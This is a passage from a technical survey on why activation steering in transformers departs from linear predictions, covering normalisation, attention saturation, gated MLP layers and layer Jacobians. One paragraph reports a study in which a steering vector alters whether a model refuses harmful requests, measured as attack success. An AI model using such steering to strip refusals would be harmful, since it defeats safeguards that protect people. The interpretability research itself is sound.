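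They found that adding a fixed vector gave much the same results whether or not they rescaled the activation to its original length afterwards. But when they chose a separate coefficient for each token so that every token reached the same angle, keeping the original length led to much higher perplexity at large angles than letting the length grow. They suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. This explanation is incomplete, because normalisation gives the next attention layer the same input at either length. Any benefit must arise afterwards, when layer outputs are added to the residual stream.

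*Selective Steering* (2026), in contrast, argues that steering should preserve activation length, because distorting it takes activations outside the range the model expects and the distortions accumulate across layers. Aparin and Gaintseva's results count against a strict version of this rule at high strengths. They steered one layer per model and used a single random seed, so the best length may differ at other layers.

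### What happens as the coefficient goes to infinity

For real transformers, with normalisation and many layers after the steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the limit of an infinite coefficient. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

logits(a) = W · Norm(h + a·u + R(a))

where h is the activation at the steered layer, R(a) is the sum of the outputs of all later layers, Norm is the final normalisation and W is the matrix that converts activations into logits.

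The later outputs R(a) change with the coefficient, but they cannot grow without limit. Every later attention and MLP layer receives a normalised input, which has a limited length however long the residual stream becomes, so the layer's output is limited too. The term a·u has no such ceiling. For a large enough coefficient it dwarfs both h and R(a), and the final normalisation then discards its length. Their Proposition 4.1 states that the logits converge to

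W · Norm(u) as a → ∞, and W · Norm(−u) as a → −∞.

The proposition assumes that the researcher adds a nonzero vector at every token position. For LayerNorm, the vector's entries also cannot all be equal, because subtracting the mean would remove such a vector.

As the coefficient grows, the model's next-token probabilities approach a limit that is the same for every prompt. The experimental results are consistent with this limit. The models' average error in predicting ordinary text, measured on a million tokens, rose as the coefficient moved away from zero and then levelled off. At a coefficient of 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "ecstatic" and "laughter" for a joy vector, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for a mathematics vector.

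The same argument applies to two vectors. If a and b grow in a fixed ratio, the logits converge to W · Norm(a·u + b·v), which depends only on that ratio. If b grows while a stays fixed, the logits converge to W · Norm(v) and the effect of u disappears, even if it was strong alone.

Additivity generally fails in this limit. With RMSNorm, two orthogonal vectors of equal length and equal coefficients satisfy

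Norm(u + v) = (Norm(u) + Norm(v))/√2

Suppose a logit difference is 0 without steering and tends to 10 with either vector alone. With both vectors it tends to 20/√2 ≈ 14.1, which is less than 20, the sum of the separate effects. If the unsteered difference is instead 8, each vector alone adds only 2, and both together add 14.1 − 8 = 6.1, which is more than the sum of 4. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the unsteered logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend searching for a useful coefficient only below the point where the output becomes effectively independent of the prompt, so practitioners would avoid the regime that this limit describes.

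### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation to test how much of the error at ordinary strengths it causes. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm layer with a fixed average, which makes the layer linear. Changing all the layers at once destroyed the model's performance, so they changed one at a time and continued training on web text between changes. An extra training term kept the standard deviations similar across token positions. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered set of test text, the models without LayerNorm had a cross-entropy loss about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model.

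They then compared attribution patching with activation patching in three versions of GPT-2 Small: the original, a version with LayerNorm removed, and a control that kept LayerNorm but had the same amount of extra training. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a change from its gradient, so its error shows how far the model departs from linearity over that change. Each of the 480 prompts required the model to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to be especially inaccurate, and measured the effect as a normalised logit difference.

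Accuracy was slightly worse without LayerNorm, but essentially unchanged. For each layer, the researchers summed the absolute errors over token positions and compared the model without LayerNorm with the control. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They had expected accuracy to improve, because the gradient through normalisation misses any change in the direction of the activation.

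Another result from the same models seems to support the opposite conclusion. Direct logit attribution estimates an attention head's contribution to a logit by passing the head's output through the final normalisation with the divisor frozen at its original value. This estimate was off by 49% of the average true effect in the original GPT-2 Small and had no error in the model without LayerNorm.

The two results are compatible because freezing the divisor introduces an error that the gradient avoids. Freezing it keeps the factor √n/‖h‖ but drops the projection I − ĥĥᵀ. *Transforming Rank* (2026) also freezes the divisor, to study rescaling without the projection. Dropping the projection causes an error proportional to the head's output, so the percentage error doesn't shrink as the output gets smaller. The gradient includes the projection, so its error comes only from curvature, and that percentage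 error does shrink. The 49% figure is therefore evidence against freezing the divisor, but little evidence about how well a Jacobian would do.

The experiment suggests that normalisation is not the main source of error for patches of ordinary size, which fits the small shortfalls in the table at relative strengths up to 0.2. It is weaker evidence that normalisation contributes no error, because the extra training may have changed the attention and MLP layers, which now receive inputs of more variable size. Larger errors in those layers could have cancelled a gain from removing LayerNorm. The experiment also covers only one task in one small model, and it tests single patches, not pairs of interventions.

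In larger models, normalisation can substantially affect steering at particular layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that those at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than their neighbours. Inserting the vector just after the normalisation at the input of layer 25, instead of before it, largely restored performance. The experiment shows where performance drops, but not whether the drop comes from dividing by length or from removing the part of the vector along the activation.

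## Saturation in attention

After normalisation, the steered activation enters an attention layer, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the activation and passes some of them through a softmax. When an attention weight is close to zero or one, the softmax is saturated, and its slope is nearly zero and a poor predictor of the effect of a larger change. Both the products and the softmax can make steering effects interact.

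### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. Let x_j be the normalised activation at token position j. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

q_j = W_Q x_j,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

At position i, the head scores every position j up to i by the dot product of the query at i with the key at j. The weights and the output follow from these scores:

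score: a_j = q_i · k_j / √d

weight: s_j = exp(a_j) / Σ_m exp(a_m)

output: o = Σ_j s_j v_j

Here d is the number of entries in a key. A final matrix maps o linearly to a vector of the same length as the residual stream.

Changing the residual stream at position i alters the head's query, and so the score of every position. Changing it at an earlier position j alters the key, which affects how much weight j receives, and the value, which is the information the head copies from j.

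If a head's attention weights stayed fixed, its output would be a linear function of the normalised activations, and the effects of two changes to those activations would add exactly. Every interaction inside a head therefore involves a change in the weights. The interaction can arise in the product of queries and keys, in the softmax, or in the product of weights and values.

### The two products

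If steering changes both the query and the key, the new score is proportional to

(q + Δq)·(k + Δk) = q·k + Δq·k + q·Δk + Δq·Δk

When one vector changes the query and another changes the key, the dot product of the two changes enters the attention score only when both vectors are applied, so it is an interaction.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single-number activation of 3. W_Q is 4 and W_K is 5, so the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the activation to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360, because it adds the effect through the query with the key intact to the effect through the key with the query intact. This double counting nearly disappears for smaller changes. Reducing the activation by 10% lowers the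 product by 34.2, and the gradient predicts 36.

In steering, the term Δq·Δk often cancels. If the added vector changes every key by the same Δk, then Δq·Δk adds the same number to every score, and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. *DISCO* (2025), which adds vectors directly to queries, keys and values, proves that adding the same vector to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged. Adding a vector to the queries moves weight towards positions whose keys have a larger dot product with that vector.

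The product of weights and values behaves similarly. Writing A for the weights and V for the values,

(A + ΔA)(V + ΔV) = AV + ΔA·V + A·ΔV + ΔA·ΔV

The two middle terms are the effects of changing only the weights and only the values. The last term, ΔA·ΔV, is the interaction. Suppose a head places a weight of 0.1 on a position whose value contributes 2 to the output metric per unit of weight, and the other positions contribute nothing. Vector u raises the weight to 0.2, and vector v raises the value's contribution per unit of weight to 3. Alone, u adds 0.2 to the metric and v adds 0.1. Together they raise it from 0.2 to 0.6, an increase of 0.4 rather than the 0.3 given by adding their separate effects. The extra 0.1 is the change in weight (0.1) times the change in value (1).

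A head's attention weights sum to one, so their changes sum to zero. If steering changes every value by the same ΔV, the sum of ΔA·ΔV over positions is therefore zero. The value change then adds exactly ΔV to the head's output, however the weights change.

Neither cancellation is complete in residual-stream steering. Normalisation divides the steering vector by a different number at each position, so the changes to keys and values vary by position. Methods that steer only the positions after the prompt leave the prompt's keys and values unchanged. After the first steered layer, the changes also include the altered outputs of earlier layers, which differ between positions.

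### The softmax with two keys

With two keys, the weight on the first depends only on the difference between the two scores. Call this difference a. The softmax then reduces to the sigmoid function

σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

At a = −4 the attention weight is 0.018. If u and v each raise a by 2, either one alone raises the weight by 0.101, so additivity predicts an increase of 0.202 for both. Together they raise a to 0 and the weight to 0.5, an increase of 0.482. Starting from a = 2, where the weight is already 0.88, each vector alone again adds 0.101, but both together add only 0.117.

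| Starting a | One push of +2 | Sum of two separate pushes | Both pushes together | Prediction from the slope for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.101 | 0.202 | 0.482 | 0.071 |
| −2 | 0.381 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 0 | 0.381 | 0.762 | 0.482 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.202 | 0.117 | 0.420 |

The same two pushes are superadditive from −4 and subadditive from 0 and 2. From −2 they are exactly additive, because the sigmoid is symmetric around zero and the second push covers the mirror image of the range covered by the first. Even there, the slope at −2 underestimates their effect by almost half.

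The second derivative of the sigmoid gives the rule for small pushes. If u and v raise the score difference by δ₁ and δ₂, then

interaction ≈ δ₁δ₂ · s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)

where s is the starting weight. The interaction is positive when s is below one half and negative when it is above. For two equal pushes of size δ, its ratio to the first-order effect is δ(1 − 2s)/2. Starting from a weight near zero, each push must therefore stay below about 0.2 to keep the interaction under 10%. This limit hardly depends on how small the weight is.

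Real heads have many keys. When only one score changes, the weight at that position is still a sigmoid of the difference between that score and a constant, and the other weights keep their proportions to each other, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP*. A steering vector that alters the query changes many scores at once, so the weight on a position can rise or fall depending on how the other scores change.

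### Recomputing the softmax exactly

Kramár and colleagues arrived at the sigmoid by examining a problem with attribution patching. The gradient for a query or key passes through the softmax, so it is close to zero when the attention weight is saturated on the original prompt. Attribution patching can then rank an important query or key near the bottom.

Their correction computes the softmax exactly and keeps the linear approximation for everything after it:

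1. Run the model on both prompts and store the queries and keys.
2. For each replaced query or key, recompute the attention weights, keeping the rest of the head as it was on the original prompt.
3. Multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output metric with respect to the weights.

In the example that starts at −4, step 2 gives the true change in weight, 0.482, whereas the gradient through the softmax gives 0.071. For keys, each new weight is quick to calculate because the sigmoid needs only the old weight and the change in one score. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two runs of the model.

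They tested the correction on Pythia-12B using two prompts, one asking which country Barcelona is in and the other asking about Beijing. Standard attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far below their true importance. Many of these had large changes in attention weight, which suggests that saturation caused the errors. The correction removed most of the errors. The researchers compared only ranks, so the result shows that the correction helps find important components, but not how accurately it predicts the size of their effects.

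Replacing one query or key does not change the values, so this method never has to account for ΔA·ΔV, the product of the changes in attention pattern and values. A steering vector changes queries, keys and values together, so this term can appear. A version of the method for steering would have to compute the head's whole output exactly and linearise only the later layers.

### Redundant positions and flat paths

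Saturation can also hide the importance of positions that carry the same information. Edin and colleagues describe a head with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing the score of either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

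The interaction can be large when the scores are finite. If the scores are 5, 5 and 0, lowering either of the first two by 5 reduces the output by 0.0033. Lowering both by 5 reduces it by 0.33, fifty times the sum of the separate effects. Two steering vectors would interact in this way if each drew attention away from a different one of two redundant positions.

The gradient of the output metric z with respect to a score explains why a linear estimate misses this:

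∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_{m≠j} s_m (g_j − g_m)

where g_j is the gradient with respect to the weight on position j. The sum contains only differences. If all positions with substantial weight have the same g, the gradient with respect to each of their scores is almost zero, however much the output depends on them as a group.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the most important 1% of attention weights and selected cases where the values of g were nearly equal across the positions with weights above 0.01. On average they found 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Because they selected cases where their theory predicts an interaction, the result confirms the mechanism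 but gives little evidence of how often two arbitrary changes to a head interact.

Their method, GIM, replaces the ordinary gradient with one that estimates the effect of changing several scores together. During the backward pass it computes the softmax from scores divided by 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. Positions with different values then enter the sum above, and the gradient no longer vanishes. GIM also treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant and halves the gradient at each product to correct the double counting. On a benchmark for finding the components behind a model's behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best competing gradient method that they ran on every task. On a second measure the two performed about equally.

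The softmax change accounts for little of this improvement, judging by a related task in which the methods rate the importance of input tokens. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2 3B, GIM scored 0.72 with or without the softmax change, but 0.47 without the halving. GIM's gradient is also unsuitable for predicting the effect of a small steering vector, because it estimates the result of a large change to many attention scores. At small coefficients, the ordinary gradient is the correct slope.

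Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the original and the replaced activation. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined this for one connection between components in a model completing a sentence with the correct name. With five points on a straight path, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifth and changed only in between. The paper's method instead follows the gradient along a curved path to avoid the flat stretches. On six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, it improved how faithfully the selected connections reproduced the full model's behaviour by up to 17.7%.

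The integral of the gradient along the whole straight path equals the true effect of the replacement. A flat stretch correctly adds nothing to it, because the output doesn't change there. The error comes from using only five points when just two or three of them fall where the output changes. Zhang and colleagues measured the slope of the model's final output, so attention is only one possible cause of the flatness.

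### How much a score must change to matter

A head that places almost no weight on a position is insensitive to small changes in that position's score. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give the distance at which this ends. If the weight is w and the other scores stay fixed, the weight becomes large only once the score has risen by about

log(1/w)

The log-odds of the attention weight, log(w/(1 − w)), rise by exactly the change in score. When w is small, they start at about −log(1/w), and the weight reaches one half when they reach zero.

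For an attention weight to reach one half, its score must rise by about 2.2 if the weight starts at 0.1, 4.6 if it starts at 0.01, and 6.9 if it starts at 0.001. While the weight is small, each unit of score multiplies it by about 2.7, but the absolute increase is small. If a steering vector raises the score by 0.5 per unit of coefficient, a weight of 0.01 reaches one half at a coefficient of about 9. A test at coefficients of 1 and 2 would give almost no sign of this later increase. Normalisation may also keep the weight from reaching one half, because it limits how high the score can go.

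The result describes a single layer well. In the first layer after the intervention, the first-order prediction of the change in score correlated with the actual change at 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model. Predicting which effects would run through attention was harder. The largest rise in attention often came in a later layer, and a predictor built from the formula did no better than simple ones such as the length of the intervention vector.

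### Attention weights against values

A researcher can separate the two paths by running the steered model with every attention weight held at its unsteered value. Any remaining effect must pass through the values and the MLP layers.

Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for activation patching in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and token position. They copied either the whole activation from a second sentence or only its component along a direction they had trained to produce the second sentence's answer. Copying the component adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, so it amounts to steering at one position with a coefficient that depends on the two sentences.

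Freezing the attention weights reduced the summed effect of copying the whole activation by 10% and that of the trained directions by 39%. In one film review whose final word depends on the sentiment, the trained direction at the verb had nine times the effect of copying the whole activation, and freezing the weights removed 89% of the direction's effect.

The same experiments link attention to errors in linear estimates. The median effect was 0.96 to 1.03 times the first-order prediction for untrained directions and 1.05 to 1.19 times for trained ones. At 4,894 locations, a trained direction exceeded the largest effect that the first-order formula allows for any direction, and freezing the attention weights there removed 85% of the effect. The formula uses the gradient halfway between the two activations, which is usually more accurate than the gradient at the start, so steering experiments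 that use only the starting gradient are likely to have larger errors. Training also favours directions with large effects, and ordinary steering vectors may act less through attention.

For refusal, steering seems to work mostly through the values. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) tests a vector, computed as a difference of average activations, that changes whether a model refuses harmful requests. Freezing the attention weights at every generated token made little difference, but removing the steering effect on the values changed the rate of successful attacks by at least 45%. Removing only the steering vector's direct contribution to the values accounted for 73% of that change. This contribution is the steering vector multiplied by the value matrix, and it doesn't depend on the prompt.

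Other interventions depend on attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that steering the queries moves attention away from tokens the model needs for other tasks, more often as the strength grows. Preventing most of this movement restored performance on those tasks but also weakened the intended effect on truthfulness. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) uses steering to select what each loop computes in looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. In the model Ouro, steering produced 251 correct answers out of 256 on a task that the unsteered model always failed. Copying only the steered attention weights into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers, and copying only the values gave none. In a smaller looped model, copying the weights reproduced only part of the effect, raising accuracy from 39% to 62%.

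A steering vector that acts mostly through values should stay additive up to larger coefficients than one that acts through attention weights. If the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is linear in its normalised inputs, so two vectors that act through values interact only through normalisation and the MLP layers. A vector that changes the attention weights also acts through the softmax, where the interaction can reach 10% after a score change of 0.2, and its changes to the weights multiply any changes to the values.

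This advantage can end abruptly as the coefficient grows. A vector that leaves the attention weights almost unchanged at a coefficient of 1 may still be raising the score of some position, and at a higher coefficient that score can rise by log(1/w). Results with frozen weights therefore may not hold at strengths other than the one tested. Repeating the four-run test at several coefficients, with the weights free and then frozen, would show how much of the interaction between two vectors comes from attention and at what coefficient that contribution begins.

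## Gating in MLP layers

The steered activation next reaches an MLP layer, whose neurons have thresholds. In most current models, the layer also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the steering vector. Thresholds cause interactions mainly in neurons that are close to switching on or off, but the multiplication can cause them in any neuron.

### Ordinary and gated layers

Let x be the normalised activation at one position. An ordinary MLP layer computes

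MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b)

Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron. The row's dot product with x, plus the neuron's bias from b, is the pre-activation z. The function φ converts z into the neuron's output, which scales the column of W_out that the neuron contributes to the residual stream. Three common choices for φ are

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z·σ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and σ is the sigmoid. All three are close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z.

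A gated MLP layer has two input matrices and multiplies their results neuron by neuron:

GLU(x) = W_out (φ(W_g x) ⊙ W_r x)

A neuron's output is φ(g)·r, where g is its entry of W_g x and r is its entry of W_r x. The factor φ(g) is the gate, and r is the linear branch. The layer is called SwiGLU if φ is SiLU (also called Swish) and GeGLU if φ is GELU.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared these layers at equal parameter counts. On held-out text, the log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU. A bilinear layer, which multiplies the two branches without any φ, reached 1.648, giving about two thirds of GeGLU's improvement over ReLU.

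Most current open models use gated layers. Llama and Qwen models use SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), and Gemma uses a GELU gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). GPT-2 has ungated layers with GELU.

### The first-order response and the product it omits

In an ordinary layer, each neuron passes on a small change in its pre-activation multiplied by the slope φ′(z). For a gated layer, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, give the first-order response to a change Δx. In the notation above it is

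ΔGLU ≈ W_out [φ′(g) ⊙ r ⊙ (W_g Δx) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_r Δx)]

where g and r now stand for the vectors of all neurons' values. They call the term with W_g the gated path. It describes a change in the gate while the linear branch keeps its old value. The term with W_r, the un-gated path, describes a change in the linear branch while the gate keeps its old value. The formula leaves out everything of second order in Δx, which is where the interactions are.

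For a single neuron with gate G = φ(g), suppose that u changes the gate by ΔG and v changes the linear branch by Δr. Then

(G + ΔG)(r + Δr) = G·r + ΔG·r + G·Δr + ΔG·Δr

Alone, u changes the output by ΔG·r and v changes it by G·Δr. Applying both adds a further change of ΔG·Δr, which is exactly the interaction, however large the coefficients are. The effect of v through this neuron is proportional to the gate, so if u raises the gate by 10%, the effect of v rises by 10%.

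The product can account for the entire effect. For a SiLU neuron with g = 0 and r = 0, raising only g to 2 or only r to 1 leaves the output at zero, but doing both gives 1.76.

Most steering vectors change both branches. Let g_u and r_u be the changes that u makes to g and r, and g_v and r_v those that v makes. Differentiating φ(g)·r twice gives, to second order,

interaction ≈ φ″(g)·r·g_u·g_v + φ′(g)·(g_u·r_v + g_v·r_u)

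The φ″ term comes from the curvature of φ and also appears in ordinary neurons, while the φ′ term comes from the multiplication. When g is well above zero, φ is nearly a straight line, so φ″ is close to 0 and φ′ is close to 1. An ordinary neuron is then almost linear, but a gated neuron still has the φ′ term. In a bilinear layer, the product is the only source of curvature, so the second-order formula is exact at every coefficient.

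The similar product in attention cancels if steering changes every value equally. The product in gated MLPs doesn't cancel this way, but the contributions of different neurons can still offset one another because their signs vary.

For large changes, the gradient double-counts the product of gate and linear branch, as it does the product of queries and keys. Ernst and colleagues therefore halve the gradient for this product and replace the slope of φ with the ratio φ(z)/z, and they make similar changes for attention and normalisation. When they selected 64 neurons from a first-order estimate, without later refinement, the modified gradient raised accuracy in three of six combinations of model and task type and lowered it in the other three.

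### A neuron below its threshold

Two vectors that each leave a ReLU neuron below its threshold can push it above the threshold when added together. If the pre-activation is −1 and u and v each raise it by 0.8, neither changes the neuron's output alone, but together they raise it from 0 to 0.6.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the same neuron starts at +1, u lowers the pre-activation by 2, and v raises it by 0.8. Alone, u switches the neuron off and changes the output by −1, while v changes it by +0.8. Together they leave the pre-activation at −0.2, so the output is 0 and the joint effect is −1. The separate effects sum to −0.2, so the interaction is −0.8, because u switches the neuron off and removes the whole effect of v.

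GELU and SiLU curve over a range of inputs. The table gives the interaction between two equal shifts to a neuron's input, which starts at −1.

| Size of each push | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.066 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.162 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.445 | 0.299 |

The ReLU neuron is exactly additive until the two pushes together reach the threshold, at 0.5 each, and then the interaction grows quickly. The smooth functions give some interaction at every push size. Doubling the pushes from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the interaction by about five, more than the factor of four that constant curvature would give, because the neuron moves towards the point where the function curves most. SiLU's second derivative at zero is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for GELU, so its interactions near the threshold are smaller.

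These figures are for one neuron, and other neurons and later layers can add to its error or cancel it. In tests of attribution patching, the curvature at a single neuron did not predict the error of the first-order estimate.

### Linear regions

A network built only from matrices and ReLU neurons is linear, apart from a constant, as long as no neuron switches on or off. A linear region is the set of inputs that share one pattern of active neurons. The Jacobian is constant within a region, so the effects of two changes to an input add exactly if the original input, the input after each separate change, and the input after both changes all lie in the same region. In a transformer, a ReLU MLP layer has linear regions with respect to its normalised input, but the whole model does not, because normalisation and softmax are nonlinear everywhere.

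Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the distance from an input x to the nearest boundary of its region:

distance = smallest value of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖ over all neurons

Here z includes the neuron's bias. The distance is short if even one neuron has a small pre-activation relative to how fast it changes. In networks trained to classify handwritten digits, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. A line through the origin and a training example crossed roughly N regions.

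This guarantees little for steering, as an idealised layer shows. If the neurons have random weights and no biases, the probability that a given neuron switches is the angle through which steering rotates the activation, divided by 180 degrees. A steering vector orthogonal to the activation switches 3.2% of the neurons at a relative strength of 0.1, 6.3% at 0.2 and 25% at 1, and the share approaches one half as the strength goes to infinity. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, the number in GPT-2 Medium, the first switch would come at a relative strength of about 0.0008, so practically every useful steering vector is far outside the range where exact linearity holds.

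### Why many switches can still look linear

Leaving a linear region causes only a small error in the linear prediction at first. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that neighbouring regions usually transform their inputs in similar ways, since only one neuron differs between them. The output is also continuous. A neuron that has just crossed its threshold has an output near zero, and the linear prediction for it is wrong only by the distance it has moved past the threshold.

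In the random layer above, 130 of the 4,096 neurons switch at a relative strength of 0.1, and the linear prediction's error is about 21% of the length of the predicted change. At 0.2 the error is 29%. Halving the strength therefore cuts the relative error by less than a third, whereas it would halve the error for a smooth function and a small change. The percentages don't depend on the layer's width, because the typical error and the typical linear effect both grow with the square root of the number of neurons.

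The linear approximation has a smaller relative error in wider MLP layers if the neurons' linear effects on the output metric mostly have the same sign. The sum of these effects then grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the sum of mixed-sign errors grows only with the square root of that number. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than its linear prediction, but its weight in the metric can be positive or negative, so the errors tend to cancel. Steering vectors that researchers choose for a strong effect probably produce more linear effects of the same sign than random directions do, but their errors can also have the same sign if one group of neurons drives the behaviour.

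Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove a version of this averaging for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers. In a sufficiently wide network, the gradient hardly changes within a ball around the input, although neurons switch inside it. The proof uses a ball whose radius is a tiny fraction of the input's length, and it requires enormous widths. Even with one hidden layer, the smallest width must be at least on the order of the 240th power of the logarithm of the largest. The result explains how a network can stay nearly linear while neurons switch, but it gives no numerical estimate for a relative strength of 0.1 in a real model. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks also stay nearly linear.

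### Evidence from trained networks

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) measures how much GPT-2 and Pythia models, which have ungated MLP layers, depend on the nonlinearity in those layers. For each MLP layer, Balogh fitted a linear map from inputs to outputs on 10,000 tokens, replaced the layer with the map, and measured the rise in perplexity. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any single layer raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the rise was below 4% for layers 7 to 15 but 513% for layer 0.

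The small performance losses from linear replacement suggest that many middle layers are close to linear on ordinary text, but they are weaker evidence about steering. A loss can be small because the rest of the model compensates for the replacement or hardly uses the layer. The fitted map also averages over thousands of activations, so it may differ from the Jacobian on any one prompt. In GPT-2 Medium, the performance loss varied with context. Token features such as frequency and part of speech explained at most 1.3% of that variation at the three layers tested, so a coefficient that keeps a layer nearly linear on one prompt may not do so on another.

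No one appears to have directly counted how many neurons in a language model switch as a steering coefficient grows. Researchers have counted gates that flip between two prompts, but changing the prompt alters much more than one direction. *When Learning Rates Go Wrong* (2026) finds that, during training, the expected rate of switching after a small weight update is proportional to the size of the update and to the share of pre-activations near the threshold. The same geometry applies to a small steering vector.

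In the closest experiment, Black and colleagues scaled a hidden activation of the image classifier InceptionV1 up and down and measured the density of switches along the path. The density peaked about halfway between the original activation and zero. Switches became less frequent as the activation was scaled up, yet the predicted class still changed at large scales. Scaling differs from adding a vector, and InceptionV1 is not a transformer, but the result suggests that the number of switches is a poor measure of nonlinearity. The count would miss even more in a gated layer, because the product ΔG·Δr can be large even when no gate changes sign.

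## How far the Jacobian predicts the effect of a steering vector

A steering vector passes through normalisation, attention and MLP layers many times on its way to the output. The Jacobian combines the first-order responses of all these steps in one matrix, and multiplying it by the steering vector predicts the effect. How large the vector can be before the prediction fails depends on the error in each layer and on how later layers change that error.

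### The Jacobian of one layer

Let h_k be the residual stream entering layer k, and let c_k be everything that the layer's attention and MLP parts add to it:

h_{k+1} = h_k + c_k(h_k)

A small change d in h_k changes h_{k+1} by about

d + J_k d = (I + J_k) d

where J_k is the Jacobian of c_k. The identity matrix I passes the vector on unchanged, and J_k gives the layer's response to it.

Attention lets a change at one token position affect later positions, so the full Jacobian has a block for each such pair of positions. Steering only the last token requires a single block, because a change there cannot affect earlier positions. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses this setting, with one square matrix per layer.

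Automatic differentiation, the method software uses to compute gradients, can multiply the Jacobian by a vector without building the full matrix. A Jacobian-vector product gives J_k d, the output's linear response to one direction d. A backward pass multiplies from the other side and gives the response of one output number to every direction. A researcher can therefore compare 20 steering vectors on one output metric with one backward pass and 20 dot products.

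Computing the full matrix takes far more computation. If each activation has 4,096 entries, it requires 4,096 Jacobian-vector products. Skifstad and colleagues built their matrices this way, which typically added about 30% to the memory the model occupied.

### Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers

The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the chain rule multiplies their Jacobians. For a vector u added before layer 11 of a 20-layer model with coefficient a,

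change in the metric ≈ a · gᵀ (I + J₂₀)(I + J₁₉) ··· (I + J₁₁) u

Here g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the last activation, and it includes the final normalisation. Every Jacobian comes from the unsteered run.

For two layers the product expands to

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

The four terms are the original vector, each layer's response to it, and the second layer's response to the first layer's response. With ten layers, there are 1,024 such terms. The terms can cancel one another, so a vector may have little effect on the output even if every layer responds to it.

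Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, what a layer writes into the residual stream partly cancels what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two. To see which directions a layer opposes, they averaged its Jacobian with the transpose and computed the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer's response to a small change along that eigenvector contains an equal and opposite copy of the change, although the layer may also write something in other directions.

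They examined 50 cases with this correction and, in each, took the 50 eigenvectors that contributed most to the previous layer's output. Together these accounted for about 15% or more of that output's variance. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so some parts of a change disappear after one layer while others grow by half. In 50 cases without the correction, the eigenvalues clustered at zero.

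A steering vector that lies mostly in the cancelled directions needs a large coefficient even if the model responds in exact proportion to it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering must also exceed the layer's capacity to correct, which is a nonlinear effect. The correction began to weaken once they added more than about twice the previous layer's output to the activation. If they are right, the surviving part of a strong steering vector grows faster than its coefficient, and the Jacobian underestimates it.

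### How each layer's error travels

Let Δ_k be the true change in the activation at layer k, and let r_k be whatever the linear prediction for that layer misses. Then

Δ_{k+1} = (I + J_k) Δ_k + r_k(Δ_k)

This is exact, because r_k is defined as the remainder. Applying it repeatedly from layer 1 to layer 4 gives

Δ₄ = A₃A₂A₁Δ₁ + A₃A₂r₁ + A₃r₂ + r₃

where A_k stands for I + J_k. The first term is the Jacobian prediction. The others are the errors of the three layers, each multiplied by the Jacobians of the layers that follow. Later layers can enlarge an early error or shrink it.

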